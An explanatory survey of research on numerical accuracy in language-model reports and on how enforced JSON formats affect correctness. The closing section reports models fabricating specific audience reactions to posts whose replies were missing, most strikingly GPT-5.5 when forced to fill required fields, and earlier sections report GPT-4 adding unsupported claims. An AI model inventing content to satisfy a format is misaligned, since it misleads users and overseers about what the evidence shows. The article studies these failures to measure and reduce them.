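A rule-based program can describe only the relations it has rules for, whereas a language model can write new sentences for any record. If the model writes placeholders instead of names and numbers, code can still supply the values. Researchers have tried this on basketball reports, which contain many figures that a model could get wrong.

### A template with accurate numbers

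*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) introduced RotoWire, a collection that pairs about 4,900 professionally written reports on NBA basketball games with the statistics of each game. A game has 628 values on average and a report has about 337 words, so a system must also choose which values to mention.

To count correct statements, the researchers trained a program to extract facts from text. It pairs each player, team or city with each number in the same sentence and predicts what the number measures, as in (Miami Heat, 95, points). An extracted fact counts as correct if it appears in the game's data. The program makes some mistakes, since only about 92% of the facts it extracted from human reports matched the data.

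The researchers also wrote a simple template that gives the result, then one sentence for each of the six top scorers, such as "[player] scored [points] points", followed by shooting figures and rebounds. They compared it with several neural networks. The best of these could copy values from the data, but it had to choose which value to copy.

| System | Extracted facts that were correct | Correct facts per report | Human report's facts included | BLEU |
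|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 99.30% | 49.6 | 64.7% | 6.78 |
| Best neural network | 71.82% | 12.8 | 27.2% | 14.49 |

The network's reports looked more like human ones but were much less accurate. One began by reporting a home win for the Utah Jazz but then described the visiting Houston Rockets as winning "in front of their home crowd".

The template also made errors. Its last sentence always named the Dallas Mavericks and the Bulls as the teams' next opponents, which would usually be false. *Appendix for Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* lists no data fields about future games, so the score of 99.30% does not reflect this mistake. Human raters judged the networks' sentences but not the template's, so the low BLEU score is the only evidence of how well the template's text read.

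### Placeholders written by a language model

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the text but copied in the data values, as a template does. They call this method symbolically grounded generation, or SymGen, in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, and tested it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

The model receives the data in JSON, and the prompt tells it to write field names in place of values whenever it can. Here is a sentence about a game between Miami and Orlando, before and after code fills in the values:

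> The [visitor.city] [visitor.name] beat the [home.city] [home.name] [visitor.points]–[home.points].
>
> The Miami Heat beat the Orlando Magic 99–92.

(The real placeholders use double curly brackets, the notation of a template language called Jinja.)

In the direct form, the model writes the placeholders from the start. In the indirect form, it first writes the report in ordinary words, then rewrites it with placeholders in response to a second prompt. The indirect form makes the actual numbers available to the model while it composes the text, but needs about twice as many tokens. The researchers used it only with GPT-4 because GPT-3.5 often failed to follow the instruction to write ordinary text first.

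A placeholder can be wrong even when the finished text is right, because two fields may have the same value. Three of the researchers therefore checked the placeholders in direct reports on 20 games. GPT-3.5 had chosen the right field 99.77% of the time and GPT-4 99.52%. For comparison, a program searched the finished text for every value in the data and linked each match to that value's field. Its links were right only 35.40% of the time for GPT-3.5's reports and 46.10% for GPT-4's. Text matching can't distinguish between fields with the same value, such as one player's 7 rebounds, another's 7 assists and a team's 7 wins.

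The effect on text quality was mixed. The table gives BLEU scores for biographies of invented people and for basketball reports.

| Task | Model | Examples in the prompt | Ordinary text | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | GPT-3.5 | 0 | 31.15 | 26.64 | – |
| Biographies | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 30.98 | 32.43 | – |
| Biographies | GPT-4 | 2 | 32.43 | 36.83 | 37.56 |
| Basketball | GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12.26 | 9.10 | – |
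| Basketball | GPT-4 | 1 | 9.11 | 7.02 | 8.29 |

Placeholders raised the scores for biographies once the prompt included examples, but lowered them for basketball. Nobody rated the texts for fluency.

Placeholders also create a new kind of failure. If the model names a field that doesn't exist, the word "undefined" appears in the text, and if the notation is invalid, the whole text is lost. With examples in the prompt, 2% to 3% of GPT-4's biographies had at least one such error, and two of its 100 indirect basketball reports were lost. On 32 questions about company finances, GPT-3.5 gave 30 acceptable answers in ordinary text but only 21 with placeholders. Most of the faulty placeholders referred to one field, "50DayMovingAverage", probably because Jinja doesn't accept a name that starts with a digit in that position.

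A placeholder also shows where its number came from. In SymGen's display, readers can hover over a number to see its field and find it in the table. The researchers asked 60 people to check four reports each, two with these links and two without. In about half the reports, the researchers had introduced one wrong number by replacing a placeholder with another whose value differed by at most 2.

With links, people took an average of 1.98 minutes per report instead of 2.50, about 20% less time. They also found the task easier but were no better at finding the errors. This is surprising because the links should have exposed the swaps. In one practice example, the link showed that a player's "38 points" was really his team's three-point shooting percentage.

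### Flight lists that a model retypes

Many systems give a model search results and have it retype them for the user instead of using placeholders. *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (Hoang, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, measures the resulting errors in a travel assistant in commercial use.

The study used saved flight data for 50 queries under four conditions, making 200 trials. In three conditions, the model retyped the flights as a formatted table, as JSON, or as JSON with a schema supplied through the model's own interface. Average accuracy was between 87% and 89% in all three. In the fourth, the software sent the flights straight to the user's screen as data, separately from the model's text, so every value was correct by design. The response was also 3.8 times as fast as with the formatted table.

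The study counts 11% to 13% of values as corrupted, but not all of these were typing errors, because the scoring rule gives zero to a list with the wrong number of rows even if every value in it is right. The errors included wrong times, shortened names and missing rows.

Hoang's follow-up, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026), tested conversations in which a user narrows down a list of flights with requests such as "only afternoon departures". In one version of the assistant, the model typed out the remaining flights after each request. In the other, the model only turned the request into filter settings, and code applied them and displayed the flights.

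With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the retyping version answered 45.7% of 339 requests completely correctly, compared with 92.3% for the filter version. The retyping version's accuracy fell from 83% when the list had 5 flights to 6% when it had 100. The filter version made no errors in this test.

Stronger models could handle longer lists, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was still right half the time with 198 flights. None of the four models in the study is among today's strongest, so current models can probably retype even longer lists.

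The retyping version rarely invented flights. In 96 of the 99 failures that Hoang examined, nearly every value was right but the selection was wrong. In one conversation, the model listed only 55 of 74 flights. When the user then asked for afternoon departures, it listed 45, although only 11 qualified. A user could easily miss a good flight this way without any sign of the error.

Wrong filter settings caused 22 of the filter version's 26 failures. In those cases, the code displayed accurate details of flights the user hadn't asked for.

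Hoang works for AwardWise, the company that runs the assistant. The two versions also differ in how they store flights between requests, so retyping alone doesn't explain the overall gap. But the test of list length used only the first filter request in each conversation, before stored results from earlier filtering could matter. The follow-up did not measure readability, although a list of flights needs little prose.

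### Numbers that code checks before display

Another option is to let the model type a number and have code check it. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a way to do this with databases such as the World Bank's. Each value has an identifier, and the model puts a tag with that identifier around the number it writes. Before the answer appears, the display program compares the number with the value in the database. It adds a mark if they match and a warning if they don't. Untagged numbers get no mark.

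In one demonstration, the database gave economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%, and the model wrote 5.69%. The program showed a warning because it required an exact match. A looser rule could allow rounding, but if it allowed rounding to whole numbers, it would mark 6% as verified, and Solatorio's example of a hallucinated number is 6% in place of 5.7%.

Only the display program can add a mark, so the model can't fake one. But the mark confirms only that the number matches the database value named in the tag. If a sentence gave 5.69% as the inflation rate and the tag pointed to the growth figure, the number could still pass under a rule that allows rounding. The method also doesn't yet cover totals or ratios the model calculates. Solatorio gives no figures on how often models add the tags or how the marks affect readability.

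### Correct numbers in false sentences

Placeholders have the same limitation. These invented sentences use real figures from the game between Miami and Orlando, and code has filled every placeholder correctly.

| Model's text | Finished text | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Miami made [visitor.three-point percentage]% of its shots. | Miami made 46% of its shots. | Wrong field: the figure for all shots was 52% |
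| Chris Bosh led all scorers with [bosh.points] points. | Chris Bosh led all scorers with 32 points. | Wrong comparison: Nikola Vucevic scored 33 |
| Miami had [visitor.quarter 1 + visitor.quarter 3] points at half-time. | Miami had 41 points at half-time. | Wrong calculation: the first two quarters add up to 49 |
| Orlando scored only [home.points] points because its players were tired. | Orlando scored only 92 points because its players were tired. | Unsupported cause: the data doesn't mention tiredness |

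GPT-4 made several errors of this kind in a biography of Helmut Kaiser, an invented philosopher. It used the name field where the university belonged, so the finished sentence would say he "studied at Helmut Kaiser". It called him "renowned", which the record did not support. It used his burial place as his place of death, which was correct only because both were in Frankfurt. The record itself listed his language as "Germany", so code would insert "Germany" as his native language.

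Placeholders may even make comparisons harder. In one answer about company finances, the model referred to the right figures but picked the wrong company as the highest. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suggest that the values were harder to compare because the model's own text contained field names instead of numbers.

Placeholders can help with calculations, because the model can write a formula and leave the arithmetic to code. The researchers tested this on 200 school maths problems with very large numbers. GPT-4 solved 64.0% when it worked in ordinary text, 75.0% with formulas in placeholders and 79.5% when it wrote a separate program. Code does the arithmetic correctly, but it doesn't check whether the model chose the right calculation, as the half-time example shows.

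Unsupported causes may come partly from the examples in the prompt. The basketball example was a human report that praised Miami for winning without Dwyane Wade, who had a hamstring injury. The researchers replaced many of the report's numbers and names with placeholders but kept this remark, although the data has no field for injuries. A model could learn from it to add explanations, much as networks learned from WikiBio to add birth dates.

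### Claims fixed before the model writes

One way to prevent such errors is to decide what a report will claim before the model writes it. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this on reports of statistical results by comparing two systems in which code writes out the numbers. In the first, called a hybrid template, a language model chooses the findings and values for the slots. In the second, called claim-locked reporting, software first sets the source, numbers and direction of every claim, and how strongly the report may state it. The model then writes only short linking passages.

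One of their reports compares brain scans of people with obesity and people of normal weight. The two groups differed in 10,041 connections between brain regions, but only 8 differences remained when the analysis also took body mass index into account. Since the researchers had used body mass index to form the groups, the first number is misleading without the second. A hybrid template could insert 10,041 correctly and still present the differences as a separate effect of obesity. The locked claim contains both numbers, and its wording must be cautious and avoid phrases such as "independent obesity effect".

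The researchers used Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to write 20 brain reports and 800 short summaries of medical trials with each method. They measured how much the numbers overlapped between repeated runs on the same data. If one report contains 10,041, 8 and 428 and another contains only 10,041 and 428, they share two of three numbers, or 67%. People also checked some of the texts without knowing which method had produced them.

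| Measure | Free text | Hybrid template | Claim-locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shared between runs, brain reports | 32.3% | 61.1% | 98.5% |
| Numbers shared between runs, trial summaries | 74.7% | 79.5% | 100% |
| Trial summaries with invented statistics | 5.9% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Trial summaries that reversed the result | 12.0% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Overly strong statements per brain report | 2.55 | 1.85 | 0.60 |
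| Unsupported statements per brain report | 1.65 | 2.33 | 0.53 |

The hybrid template reduced invented statistics, but it did not stop the model from reporting an increase as a decrease. The figures for reversed results come from 120 summaries per method and leave out those with no clear direction, so the small difference between the hybrid template and free text could be due to chance.

In another test, consistency depended more on how the claims were chosen than on how the numbers were written. When the researchers fixed the claims but let the model type the numbers, the brain reports shared 85.0% of their numbers between runs, compared with 61.1% for the hybrid template, in which code writes the numbers. Fixing the claims and also having code insert the numbers gave 98.0%.

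The zeros in the table are less impressive than they look, because the trial data came with labels giving the direction of each result, and code copied these into the claims. If a label were wrong, every run would repeat the mistake. The researchers also left out trials that found no significant difference, whose results a model might easily overstate.

Claim-locked reporting had the lowest score on an automatic measure that checks each statement against its source, at 0.552 compared with 0.835 for free text. But the measure was unreliable. A text that reversed a result got full marks because its numbers appeared in the source. A correct account of an increase from 2.77 to 5.76 got zero because it showed the increase only through the numbers.

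Fan and colleagues did not test readability, but the reports are probably stiffer than free text because code supplies most of the content in fixed wording. The reports were quicker to produce, averaging 77 seconds with DeepSeek compared with 112 for free text.

With the same approach, code for a basketball report would find the top scorer and give the model a fixed claim that Vucevic led with 33 points. Developers would have to define such claims in advance for every subject, much as they write rules for a rule-based program. The model could still add an unsupported cause in the passages that link the claims, since the reviewers found about one unsupported statement for every two claim-locked brain reports.

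## Answers in JSON and the effect of an enforced format on correctness

In claim-locked reporting, the model writes only the passages between the facts. Most software built on language models instead fixes the form and leaves the facts to the model. A program that files receipts can't use a paragraph of prose, so developers have the model answer in JSON, often with constrained decoding to guarantee that no bracket is missing. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether enforcing a format makes the answers worse.

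Nearly all their tests use questions that have an answer, such as maths problems. A wrong answer to such a question is usually a mistake in reasoning rather than an invented fact, so the results are only indirect evidence about hallucination.

### From a schema to permitted tokens

Before the model writes anything, software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that describes every text the schema allows. It then repeats these steps for each token:

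1. A parser reads the text so far and lists the tokens that the grammar permits next, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes.
2. The model computes a probability for every token, as usual.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again. This is called renormalising.
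5. The program picks a token and adds it to the text.

In an invented example, a form for product reviews has a sentiment field that allows "positive", "neutral" or "negative". The review text is missing from the prompt, and the model gives "negative" almost no probability.

| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "positive" | 0.05 | Yes | 0.05 / 0.07 = 0.71 |
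| "neutral" | 0.02 | Yes | 0.02 / 0.07 = 0.29 |
| "There", the opening of "There is no review to judge" | 0.93 | No | 0 |

The program now writes "positive" about seven times in ten. The finished form doesn't show that the model had assigned 93% of its probability to an honest refusal.

### Keeping the model's own proportions

Masking checks whether a token can lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to produce that output. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) show this in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* with a grammar that permits 17 five-digit strings: 00000 and the 16 strings of 0s and 1s that begin with 1. They asked Mixtral, an open model, for a string that ends in 1. It produced one about 90% of the time without the grammar, but only 30% of the time with it. In about half the attempts with the grammar, the first digit was 0, after which the grammar permitted only 0s.

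*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses the same grammar with a simpler model, one that makes all the strings equally likely. Each of the 17 permitted strings should then have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. To correct this, the software has to multiply the probability of each token by the chance that the model, writing freely from there, would end up with a valid string:

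| First digit | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 16/32 | 16/17 |

Nobody can compute exactly how likely a real language model is to reach a valid ending, because that would mean running the model on every possible continuation. Another way to get the right proportions is to let the model write freely and discard every invalid output, but a strict grammar can rule out almost all of them.

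Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, estimates the chance from earlier attempts. It begins as ordinary constrained decoding. After each output, it calculates how much probability the mask removed during generation and lowers the weight of that path. Once it has produced 00000, it rarely produces it again. The first output is no better than with ordinary masking, but the proportions approach the correct ones with more attempts. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that the method becomes slow when there are many invalid strings, because it must encounter each one before ruling it out.

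This correction would not help with the missing review, because it can't bring back an answer that the schema leaves out. It restores the model's proportions among the permitted answers, and those are still 0.71 and 0.29.

### Worse maths in JSON

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) started the dispute with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, which tested five models, all now old, on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. In Last Letter, the model joins the last letters of four names, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives "NRDN". In DDXPlus, it picks one of 49 diseases for a patient. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in ordinary text, in JSON requested in the prompt, and in JSON mode, a setting that model providers offer to ensure valid JSON.

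| Task | Model | Ordinary text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GSM8K | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Last Letter | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Last Letter | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| DDXPlus | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| DDXPlus | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |

JSON mode greatly reduced accuracy on Last Letter, and the order of the fields explains much of the drop. In all its JSON-mode replies, GPT-3.5 put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it had to give the four letters before working them out. Models often did better at diagnosis in JSON, and Tam and colleagues suspect that a narrower choice of answers helped.

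They also tried a newer setting that enforces a particular schema, using GPT-4o mini, and most of the loss of accuracy disappeared. Accuracy on GSM8K was 91.7%, compared with 94.6% in ordinary text, and on Last Letter it was slightly higher with the schema (86.1% against 83.1%).

The rebuttal came from .txt, a company that works on constrained decoding. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, found that one of the JSON-mode prompts for Last Letter included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and accuracy was now slightly higher with enforcement than without, at 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter and 44% against 41% on a task about tracking shuffled objects. The four-point lead on Last Letter amounts to only six of its 150 questions, and the company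 has an interest in the result. Still, the faulty prompt makes the lowest JSON-mode scores poor evidence about enforcement.

Kurt also showed how much the measured accuracy depends on the scoring method. Tam and colleagues had used a language model to find the final answer in each reply, which gave an accuracy of 57% for one set of recorded Last Letter replies. For the same replies, a strict text search gave 35% and a more flexible one gave 61%. This spread is larger than many of the effects in dispute.

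Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, later tested the effect of enforcing JSON without mentioning it in the prompt. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters solved 77% to 85% of the GSM8K problems when they wrote freely. With JSON enforced but not described, only 15% to 52% of their replies were both correct and valid, and more than half of the replies from one model, Gemma 2, were exact duplicates. With prompts that an automatic optimiser had rewritten to get good JSON, the models reached 84% to 87% without enforcement. The researchers' company developed the optimiser, but the low scores for undescribed JSON support Kurt's complaint.

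### Asking for a format and enforcing it

A drop in accuracy could come from the request for JSON or from the masking. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two effects separately by giving models the same prompt with and without enforcement. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial ones. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and the tasks were competition maths, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing.

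On the reasoning tasks, requesting a format lowered the open models' accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the request alone produced it. Enforcement raised the share of replies in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. When no format was requested, accuracy was 61.5%.

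One likely reason for the loss of accuracy is that the models wrote less. The formatted reply was shorter than the free one in 71% of the comparisons, and correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length had changed the most. This is a correlation, but the results of two remedies also support the explanation. When a model answered freely first and converted the answer to the format in a second pass, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened in 2. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering improved accuracy in 43 combinations but worsened it in 11.

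Formatting requirements also made writing worse. An LLM judge scored texts by Qwen3 32B at 56.7% when the model wrote freely and about 7 points lower when it wrote in LaTeX. Removing the LaTeX commands before judging did not raise the score, so the prose itself had become worse. When the model added the formatting in a second pass, the score dropped by only half a point.

Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost no accuracy when the prompt requested a format, and often gained some. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise reports that the same prompting technique can be harmless for strong models and very harmful for weak ones. However, four commercial models are too few to generalise from, and GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy fell by 59 points when Lee and colleagues enforced XML on maths problems. It filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed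 to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforced JSON caused no such drop, and the researchers suspect that the model's training had covered only JSON.

### Writing a draft first

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, put most of the blame on enforcement. They call the total probability of the permitted tokens the feasible mass, α, and measure the distortion of a whole output by adding up a term for each token:

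> distortion = log(1/α₁) + log(1/α₂) + … + log(1/α_T)

If the permitted tokens already hold all the probability, α is 1 and the term is zero. In the invented review form, α is 0.07 and the term is about 2.7 (with natural logarithms). The opening bracket of a JSON object often has a very small α, because a model would normally begin its answer with an ordinary word. The forced bracket then affects everything the model writes after it.

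In their remedy, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, the model first writes a draft with no restrictions, then writes the JSON under enforcement with the draft in its prompt. The draft makes the right JSON much more probable, so the mask has less to remove. In one example, the question was "If 3(2x-1) = 81, what is x?" and the schema had only an answer field. Ordinary enforcement gave 27, the intermediate value of 2x − 1. With a draft, the model gave the correct answer, 14.

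Reddy and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four problem sets: two of maths problems, one that asks for formulas, and one of logic problems. An answer counted only if it was correct and in the right format. Drafting raised the average score from 32.9% to 43.5%. On GSM8K, a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 49.4% to 73.9%, and one with 14 billion from 86.4% to 95.2%.

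Tam and colleagues had already tried drafting first, by answering in prose and converting the answer afterwards. This requires a second call to a model, which can introduce errors as it copies the answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second call by letting the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token, and enforcing the format from then on.

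Reddy's group and Lee's both found that separating reasoning from formatting helps, but they disagree about what causes the loss. Reddy's group also tested the effects of requesting JSON and enforcing it separately, on MATH-500, the same 500 competition problems that Lee's group used. Requesting JSON lowered scores by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and enforcing it lowered them by a further 9.4 to 27.6. Lee's group found that the request caused the larger loss.

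Part of the explanation may be in how Reddy and colleagues counted. Their test of the request gave credit for a right answer in any format. Their main experiment also had a condition that asked for JSON without enforcing it, but there only valid JSON counted. The table puts the results for MATH-500 side by side, as percentages:

| Model size | No format | JSON requested, any format counts | JSON requested, only valid JSON counts | JSON enforced |
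|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 7 billion | 71.4 | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 |
| 14 billion | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 |

If the prompts in the two experiments were much the same, many of the right answers in the third column came in replies that were not valid JSON. Those models had partly ignored the request, and may have reasoned more freely as a result. Enforcing the format removed that freedom, but it did not lower these three models' scores by the stricter count.

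That doesn't remove the conflict, because enforcement also made many more replies valid in Lee and colleagues' tests, but accuracy hardly changed. Other differences could matter too. Reddy and colleagues' schema had a list of steps, while Lee and colleagues' had one field for all the reasoning. Lee and colleagues also had an LLM judge compare the maths answers, after finding that automatic matching missed correct answers in unfamiliar notation and exaggerated the loss. The two groups also used different models, and neither paper shows which difference is responsible.

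### Valid form and correct content

Those experiments measure how well models reason. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, asks a question closer to that of an ordinary form, which is whether the values in a valid output are right. The study tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or writing commands for other software. It scored the structure and the content separately. These are the results without enforcement and with XGrammar, one of the two programs that Chavan used to enforce the schemas:

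| Model | Valid structure, free | Valid structure, enforced | Content score, free | Content score, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Enforcing the format made every output valid and raised the content scores of the four models that had made mistakes. Some of that gain came only from correcting the form of the answers. Two models had apparently read the prices on a receipt correctly but written them as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks or "$4.98", where the schema required a plain number, so their content score for the task was zero. Enforcement made them write numbers, and the score rose to 1.

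Enforcing the format could not supply what a model had left out. One task called for two commands, a web search and an email. Qwen3 0.6B wrote only the search, with or without enforcement, and the output was valid because the schema required at least one command. Llama 3.2 1B wrote both under enforcement, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still got full marks because the score checked only that the email had a body.

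With 14 tasks, one failure lowers a model's share of valid outputs by about seven points, so small differences between the models mean little.

A model can also give correct answers in an invalid format. In Galeone and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o solved 95.7% of the GSM8K problems when a simple prompt asked for JSON, but none of its replies counted as valid because it had wrapped each one in the markers that programmers use to set off code. Enforcing the format would have prevented this, but enforcement takes extra time. Chavan found that XGrammar slowed most of the models by less than 4%, while the other program, Outlines, slowed most of them by 9% to 13%. In Galeone and colleagues' setup, enforcement made replies take 3.6 to 8.2 times as long.

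### A proof that enforcement does no harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, a later paper from the group behind the trigger-token method, prove that enforcement can't lower accuracy under certain conditions. The proof follows from renormalising:

> P(right answer, enforced) = P(right answer, free) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens at one step on the way to the right answer, which Reddy and colleagues call the feasible mass. No Z can be greater than 1, so dividing by them cannot lower the probability of the right answer.

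Here is an invented case in which every invalid reply goes wrong at its first token:

| Reply | Free | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the required format | 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 |
| Wrong answer in the required format | 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | 0 |

The proof depends on these assumptions:

- The prompt and the expected format are the same with and without enforcement.
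- The model has already written its reasoning, and that reasoning is the same in both cases.
- The schema permits the right answer.
- At every step, at least one permitted token has a probability above zero.
- A right answer in the wrong format counts as wrong.

The result is compatible with Park and colleagues' finding that masking distorts a model's proportions. With the model that makes all five-digit strings equally likely, masking does not lower the probability of 10101, which is 1/32 with or without the grammar. But that probability would rise to 1/17 if the valid strings stayed equally likely. Instead, all the probability that masking takes from the invalid strings goes to 00000.

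The result is also compatible with a loss from reasoning in JSON, because the proof takes the reasoning as given. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the effect could be positive or negative if the schema covers the reasoning too. Nor does the result contradict the large losses in Reddy and colleagues' test, which gave credit for right answers outside the format.

Nguyen and colleagues' experiments used eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on GSM8K, Last Letter, a version of Last Letter with eight names, and problems from a 2026 maths competition. They distinguish between enforcing only the format and also limiting the answer itself, for example to exactly four letters. These are the percentages of correct answers for Last Letter:

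| Model | Where it reasons | Not enforced | Format enforced | Format and four letters enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | In free text | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | In free text | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | In free text | 54.2 | 55.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Inside the JSON | 0 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | In free text | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Inside the JSON | 23.1 | 86.7 | 88.9 |

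Enforcing the format alone changed little for models that reasoned in free text, because most of their answers already followed it. The jump from 23.1% to 86.7% for Qwen3.5 9B probably came largely from replies that had previously been counted as wrong because they broke the format. Qwen3 1.7B did far worse when it reasoned inside the JSON, even with enforcement. This supports Lee and colleagues' view that the loss of accuracy comes mainly from working in the format and not from the mask.

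The limit of four letters helped in a different way. One model had correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya". With the limit, it answered "oyaa". The limit works because the developers knew the length of the answer in advance. It doesn't ensure that the letters are right, so a model that had misread a name would still give four letters.

The proof covers only the probability of a right answer. Hallucination also depends on the probability of a wrong one, which enforcement raises from 0.20 to 0.25 in the invented case. Some of the replies that enforcement removes may be harmless, such as a correct answer with a stray bracket, but others may be admissions that the model doesn't know. Counting both as failures is the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise for rewarding guesses. The proof doesn't apply to the review form, because the schema did not permit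 the right response, which was a refusal. Enforcement reduced the probability of that refusal from 0.93 to zero.

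## A required field when there is no evidence

The form for product reviews had no place for a refusal, so its output did not show that the review was missing. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested thirteen language models on forms with the same flaw. The models had to describe how people were reacting to a social-media post, but the input gave only the number of replies, not their text. Usman compared answers in prose with answers in JSON and concluded that the form itself causes hallucination. The results support this for GPT-5.5, but most of the other models invented reactions in prose too.

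### One post in three formats

Each model received the same 40 posts and answered the same question in three formats. The first was two to four sentences of prose. The second was a JSON schema with escape values, which let the model indicate that it had no answer. Some fields were enums (fixed lists of allowed values) that included "insufficient_evidence", and text and list fields could be null (empty). The third was a schema without escape values that required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction.

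The post and answers below are invented, but the two counts come from one of Usman's examples.

> "The city should close its centre to cars on Sundays." 12,400 likes, 870 replies

| Format | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Prose | The post has 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but the text of the replies is missing, so I can't tell what people think. |
| JSON with escape values | {"sentiment": "insufficient_evidence", "themes": null, "reaction": null, "controversy": "insufficient_evidence"} |
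| JSON with required fields | {"sentiment": "mixed", "themes": ["traffic", "local shops", "air quality"], "reaction": "Nice idea, but what about deliveries?", "controversy": "high"} |

Since the input contains no replies, any specific claim about them is a fabrication. A program could therefore score the JSON by checking whether the fields held concrete values or escape values. The prose needed an LLM judge, which agreed with a second judge on 93% of answers. As a check, Usman included posts with three real replies that all took the same side, and the judge marked no answers about these posts as fabricated.

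### Fabrication with and without a form

The table gives the percentage of answers that contained fabricated reactions. Each figure comes from 40 answers, except the two JSON figures for Opus, which come from 53 each. The first nine models are open, and the last four are commercial.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields | Change from prose to required fields (points) |
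|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 | +2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 | +35 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 | +18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 | +5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 | +8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 | +12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 | −55 |
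| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 | −8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 | +13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 | +98 |

GPT-5.5 fabricated all 40 answers when it had to fill required fields, but only one of 40 in prose and none when it had an escape value, so it could evidently detect that the replies were missing. In one required-field answer, it called opinion "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not seen.

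No other model changed nearly as much in that direction. Nine of the thirteen had already fabricated in 82% or more of their prose answers. The open models averaged 91% in prose, so a form couldn't raise their rate much. Haiku changed in the opposite direction. It described the imaginary crowd in more than half of its prose answers, but when the schema required every field, it refused all 40 times and explained in prose why it couldn't fill them in honestly. Opus refused 39 times out of 53.

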